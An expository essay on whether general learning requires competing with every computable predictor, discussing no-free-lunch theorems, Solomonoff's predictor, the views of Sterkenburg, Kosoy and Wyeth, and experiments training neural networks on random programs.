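No learner that runs on a computer can compete with every computable predictor, and if secure cryptography exists, no efficient learner can compete with every efficient one. Researchers accept these results but disagree about what they mean for general learning. Some treat competing with every computable predictor as an ideal that real learners should approach. Others think a learner can be general in any useful sense while ignoring most computable hypotheses.

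### The no-free-lunch theorems

No-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general learning. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state a version for classification in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. A learner sees the labels of some inputs from a finite set and guesses the labels of the rest. Averaged over all ways of labelling the inputs, every learner gets the same share of its guesses right, which is half when there are two labels.

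Suppose there are ten inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the learner has seen eight of the labels. Four labellings agree with what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two inputs. Each of these two inputs is labelled 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so it makes no difference what the learner guesses.

People often cite these theorems to argue that every learning method has to suit a particular kind of problem. Lattimore and Hutter answer that it is unreasonable to give every labelling equal weight, as the theorems' average does. With equal weights, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one. Almost all labellings, like almost all strings, have no pattern, so a learner that did perfectly on the few that have one would hardly improve its average.

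If the average uses Solomonoff's prior instead, some learner gets more than half its guesses right. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". In their theorem, the learner may see all but ten of the labels, however many inputs there are, and still have only a tiny advantage. In the proof, this advantage comes from a single rule, which labels everything 1 and has a noticeable share of the prior because its description is short.

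Their other theorem is more useful because it doesn't average over rules. It applies to a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. If the examples are a small random share of the inputs, the learner's error rate on the rest is at most about twice the rule's complexity in bits divided by the number of examples. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples out of a million inputs, the bound is 2%, ignoring smaller terms. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because a patternless rule is about as complex as the whole list of labels, and for a rule that complex the bound allows any error rate.

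The examples have to be varied. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings and the label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and mislabel the other eight. The learner is also uncomputable, though Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression software could replace Kolmogorov complexity.

### Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard

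In 1997 Solomonoff proposed using his method as a "gold standard" for learning systems. A real learner can limit the length and running time of the programs it considers, and it gets closer to the ideal as those limits rise. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, in which philosophers look for norms of reasoning that people can't fully meet but can approximate.

Sterkenburg doubts that this ideal offers much guidance. For any computable predictor, one can define a universal machine with that predictor built in, so that a crude approximation to Solomonoff's method on that machine is the predictor itself. Every method ever used therefore counts as an approximation. There are also infinitely many versions of the ideal, one for each universal machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. The only advantage they share is that they learn every computable source,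 which no computable approximation can do. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

The philosopher Sven Neth has described a related dilemma, in which defenders of Solomonoff's method can't use both of their answers to two complaints. One complaint is that the method is uncomputable, and defenders can answer that it has computable approximations. The other is that it depends on the choice of machine, and they can answer that different versions eventually agree on data from a computable source. The answers conflict because two computable approximations may never agree.

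A defender can answer part of this criticism. A machine with a billion-bit predictor built in takes about a billion bits to describe in an ordinary programming language, unless the predictor has a shorter description. Anyone who chooses an ordinary language in advance can therefore recognise most contrived approximations, even without an exact definition of "ordinary". Raising the limits also has a definite benefit, since a mixture over all programs of up to 60 bits competes with about a thousand times as many programs as one over programs of up to 50 bits, but it takes about a thousand times as long to run. Someone with a fixed amount of computing time has to leave most programs out, and the ideal provides no way to choose which.

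The connection with simplicity is looser than it appears. Solomonoff's prior comes from feeding fair coin flips to a universal machine, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. But a biased coin would also work. If it lands 1 nine times out of ten, a program of fifty 1s has a weight of about 0.5%, while one of fifty 0s has a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰. Sterkenburg has proved that almost any computable source of random bits gives the same class of priors as fair coins, provided one can change the universal machine to match. These priors are reliable because each gives a positive weight to every hypothesis in its class, and Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs adds to this explanation.

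### Computability as one more assumption

Sterkenburg argues that every learning method rests on restrictive assumptions that suit only some circumstances. He calls this a basic lesson of machine learning, citing a 2021 paper he wrote with Peter Grünwald on the no-free-lunch theorems. One such assumption, though a broad one, is that a computable source generates the data. Putnam's proof shows that any learner that runs on a computer must assume something narrower. Sterkenburg advises finding out what a learner assumes and for which data those assumptions are appropriate.

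The exact form of a no-free-lunch theorem depends on how success is defined, and Sterkenburg accepts that some weak definitions allow a free lunch. One example is the two-line bound for mixtures, which holds on any data but restricts the competitors the learner is compared with.

Every learner makes assumptions, but some assumptions are much more restrictive than others. A straight-line fit fails on any regular cycle. A mixture over all programs of up to 50 bits that meet a generous time limit fails only where all of those programs fail. Putnam's theorem applies to both, since some computable sequence defeats each of them, but the mixture is far more general. A learner that doesn't compete with every computable hypothesis can still cover nearly everything that anyone wants to predict, if it leaves out the right hypotheses.

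### Kosoy's argument from human generality

Kosoy would leave out intractable hypotheses and keep a rich but tractable class, which is the aim of the frugal universal prior in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. In a 2018 online discussion, Kosoy gave analytic functions as an example of helpful structure. These are smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, whose exact values on any short interval determine their values everywhere else. Programs in general lack this property, since a program can start behaving differently after the billionth input, and nobody could learn that from the first million. Even for analytic functions, small measurement errors can spoil the extrapolation, so this kind of structure isn't enough by itself.

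Kosoy also argues from human history that a fairly simple algorithm may be able to learn such a class. The argument compares two views of intelligence. On the first, some simple algorithm can solve any problem in a very broad domain. On the second, intelligence is a large collection of unrelated algorithms for particular problems, and only crude trial and error can produce them. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes a possibility similar to the second view, in which the brain's many mechanisms evolved in response to many different selection pressures.

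Evolution shaped the human brain through trial and error on prehistoric problems such as gathering food. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated algorithms, Kosoy argues, this process should have produced a brain that could solve those problems and, barring an extraordinary coincidence, almost no others. But if a simple general algorithm exists, trial and error had a reasonable chance of finding it, because there are few short algorithms to try. Humans later landed on the moon, which is much less surprising if such an algorithm exists.

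One commenter replied that the brain looks like the kind of messy collection Kosoy was arguing against. Kosoy answered that the brain might still contain a simple core, perhaps inefficient and buggy, surrounded by the remains of earlier designs.

A commenter also raised a more serious objection, that intelligence may consist of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter compared it to the human body, which has no simple core but has many features that are useful for many different physical tasks. Kosoy disagreed about the body, arguing that a spine, jointed arms and legs, and hands with fingers are probably enough to do nearly everything people can do physically, and that the other details only make the body more efficient. Kosoy found the view of intelligence plausible, but expected only a few of the innovations to matter if one ignores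 moderate differences in speed and regret.

Human history doesn't settle this disagreement. The moon landing is strong evidence that human intelligence is more than a collection of narrow tricks, but many moderately general innovations would also have let people solve new problems. If both views make the moon landing equally likely, it doesn't change the odds between them. Getting from gathering food to building rockets also took many generations of people who taught each other and wrote things down, so some of the generality may lie in language and institutions. There is also a selection effect, because only a species with general abilities can discuss how it got them. That humans have these abilities is therefore little evidence about how easily evolution finds them.

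Kosoy was more confident that a mathematical theory of intelligence is possible than that a simple algorithm exists, and hoped that such a theory would show whether the algorithm exists.

Nobody can predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator without the seed, even though the program that produces it is short and fast. People therefore fail to compete with some very simple hypotheses, yet they still do science, learn languages and build rockets. If humans count as general learners, general learning doesn't require competing with every computable hypothesis. Anyone who insists that it does must accept that humans are general only to a degree, and that "general" describes an ideal that nothing in existence meets.

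### Why capable learners may be complicated

Wyeth expects a highly capable learner to be complicated, even if learning starts from something simple. *Paradigms for computation* allows for a fairly simple core that grows into a powerful learner, much as life grew through evolution. One of Wyeth's reasons is Legg's theorem on the length of general predictors, although pretraining on data hidden from the adversary weakens this argument.

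*Glass box learners want to be black box* gives other reasons, one of which is Manuel Blum's speedup theorem. Some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster on nearly all inputs. A commenter on Wyeth's post explained that the faster programs skip long calculations by storing the answers in a table. Each improvement needs a longer table, so the programs get longer without limit. This supports Wyeth's view, but the problems in Blum's theorem are artificial, and ordinary learning problems may not behave this way.

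Wyeth also argues that if understanding the world means compressing one's knowledge of it, a learner that understands a great deal may look like noise to anyone who examines it. A file that is as short as possible looks like noise because it contains no pattern that could be used to shorten it further. Wyeth adds that some circuits may work for reasons that depend on mathematics hundreds of years ahead of ours, or that have no short explanation.

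This conflicts with Kosoy's view less than it seems to, because Kosoy's simple algorithm is a way of learning, and what it learns can be as complicated as the world. A Bayesian mixture takes two lines to define, but after enough data its weights may encode a vast number of facts. The remaining disagreement is about skill at learning. Training a large language model produces the ability to learn from a prompt as well as a store of facts. As Wyeth puts it, "even the learner is learned". If most of a system's ability to learn comes from training, a theory of the simple starting program may explain little about how the trained system learns.

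Wyeth also warns against drawing practical conclusions from impossibility theorems too quickly. Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to a fixed list of axioms that a program can generate, but the physicist Roger Penrose and others inferred from it that no computer could do mathematics as people do. A computer connected to the world can take in new information and adopt new axioms, as mathematicians do. Putnam's theorem needs similar care because its bad sequence comes from running a copy of the learner, and most data aren't produced that way.

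### Whether a simple world is easy to learn

A commenter on *Paradigms for computation* suggested that simple learners could succeed because the laws of physics seem to have a short description, which would put a low limit on the complexity of the world. Wyeth replied that this leaves out "indexical complexity", the information needed to locate the learner within the world. A learner gets its data from a few sensors in one place, so a program that predicts those data has to specify where the sensors are.

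Specifying the location alone may not take much information, since about 266 bits are enough to pick out one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Chance events can add far more. If the laws of physics don't determine how a million events turn out, describing what happened takes about a million bits on top of the laws. Some of these events, such as the accidents that gave a town its name or a species its colour, leave traces that recur in the data. A learner can't derive those facts from physics and has to learn them from observation.

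Making predictions from a short description can also take a lot of computation. A glass of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. A computer that could update 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about three months to update them all once. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of around a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one second would take that computer more than 200 trillion years. Yet anyone can predict that the water will boil if it gets hot enough.

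That prediction works because the water follows a rule that takes much less computation to use than the laws governing its molecules. A learner needs the world to contain many such shortcuts and must be able to find them. Simple laws don't guarantee either. A secure pseudorandom generator also has a short description, but an efficient learner can't find any shortcut to its output. One participant in the 2018 discussion similarly argued that if physics is simple, an agent with unlimited computing time could start out knowing it, but that no comparable argument applies to an agent with limited time. A simple prior works well for such an agent, but this is a further fact about the world that needs its own explanation.

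### Training networks on random programs

Experiments can test how much of this structure an efficient learner finds. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. In theory, the network with the lowest average log loss on such data gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian mixture over the programs. It wouldn't have to run all the programs to make a forecast, because training would already have done the heavy computation. This assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training finds the right weights. They acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

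Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote the programs in a seven-instruction language that can express any computation given unlimited time and memory. But in the experiments, each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols, with 17 possible values for each symbol. They compared five kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. They trained each kind in three sizes, with three random starting points for each size. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million in all.

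They also trained networks on two simpler kinds of data. One came from fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The other came from sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a variable number of recent bits. A tree describes each source by showing which recent bits matter and what probability they give for the next bit.

The tree data provided the most exact test, because the best possible predictor, a mixture over all trees up to a chosen depth, is known and fast enough to run. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and the experiment allowed depths of up to 24. But different trees share branches, so the predictor only has to update about 25 numbers after each bit. This sharing is a good example of the structure Kosoy is looking for, since it makes a mixture over an enormous class fast to compute. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched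 this predictor on sequences of the length they were trained on.

Nobody could calculate the best possible forecasts for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor from the length of the program that had produced each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. Every kind of network had a lower average loss than this limit, which shows that the networks had learned a lot, since they never saw the programs. But Solomonoff's predictor doesn't see them either, and it can do much better than the limit because it combines all the programs that could have produced the data, so the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to it.

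Larger networks generally did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. Some of what the networks learned from random programs also carried over to the other data. Transformers benefited most on the algorithmic tasks, though their accuracy rose only slightly, and LSTMs benefited most on the tree data.

The transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way transformers represent each symbol's position. LSTMs, which don't use that method, did better. The full demand sets a fixed limit on the extra loss however long the data, so a predictor that gets worse once the data exceed its training length hasn't learned to meet it.

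Random programs also rarely produce anything that people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare but is extremely unlikely to, whereas the data for language models come from people. They would like to make useful programs more common in the training data, and they prove that the prior remains universal if every program keeps a positive probability and the probabilities approach zero as programs get longer. In their own programming language, changing the probabilities made interesting programs 137 times as common. This illustrates Sterkenburg's objection, because universality permits all these choices equally even though the choice makes a large practical difference.

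Other evidence comes from untrained networks. In a 2025 paper that Sterkenburg discusses, Chris Mingard and colleagues randomly chose the parameters of simple networks that compute functions from bits to bits, and recorded how often each function appeared. Functions that the standard Lempel–Ziv compression method could describe briefly were exponentially more common than others. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why neural networks generalise, and see a similarity to Solomonoff induction.

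Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but doubts that Solomonoff induction adds anything to it. Lempel–Ziv compression relies on repeated passages, so it can hardly shorten the binary digits of π, though a short program can print them. Preferring functions that compress well this way is one particular assumption about the world, and researchers still have to find out which data it suits.

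### What an average can show about the worst case

Grau-Moya and colleagues measured each network's average performance on 6,000 randomly generated test sequences. They didn't look for the sequences on which each network does worst, and they say they can't guarantee that the networks are as universal as Solomonoff's predictor.

A learner with a low average loss can still fail completely on some sequences. A predictor that guesses evenly among 17 symbols loses about 4.1 bits per symbol, or 1,046 bits on a sequence of 256. A network whose average loss is one bit per sequence above the ideal might lose about one extra bit on every sequence, or it might match the ideal on 99.9% of sequences and do no better than guessing on the rest, even though a short program predicts them perfectly. Any prior over infinitely many programs gives 99.9% of its weight to some finite group of them, so a learner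 can have a low average loss while failing on all but finitely many programs.

More random testing provides only limited assurance. If 6,000 random tests turn up no failures, we can be 95% confident that the network fails on fewer than about one sequence in 2,000. But if all seven instructions are equally likely, a particular program of 14 instructions comes up about once in 680 billion tries, so the chance that it appears even once among the 64 million training sequences is about one in 10,000. The network may still predict this program's output well by generalising from other programs, but its average performance provides almost no evidence either way. A learner that met the full demand would lose at most about 39 bits more than this program on any data.

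Conversely, the worst-case theorems imply little about average performance. Putnam's theorem guarantees that each of these networks fails on some computable sequence, and Fortnow's theorem implies that none of them could predict the output of a secure generator. Neither theorem made it likely that the networks would do badly on ordinary random programs, and they did not do badly in the tests. Their good averages are therefore evidence that one efficient method can learn many different patterns, which is all that Kosoy's more modest demand requires of prediction. This evidence applies only to data like those in the tests. The rare failures may become common if an opponent chooses the data or the learner moves to a very different environment.
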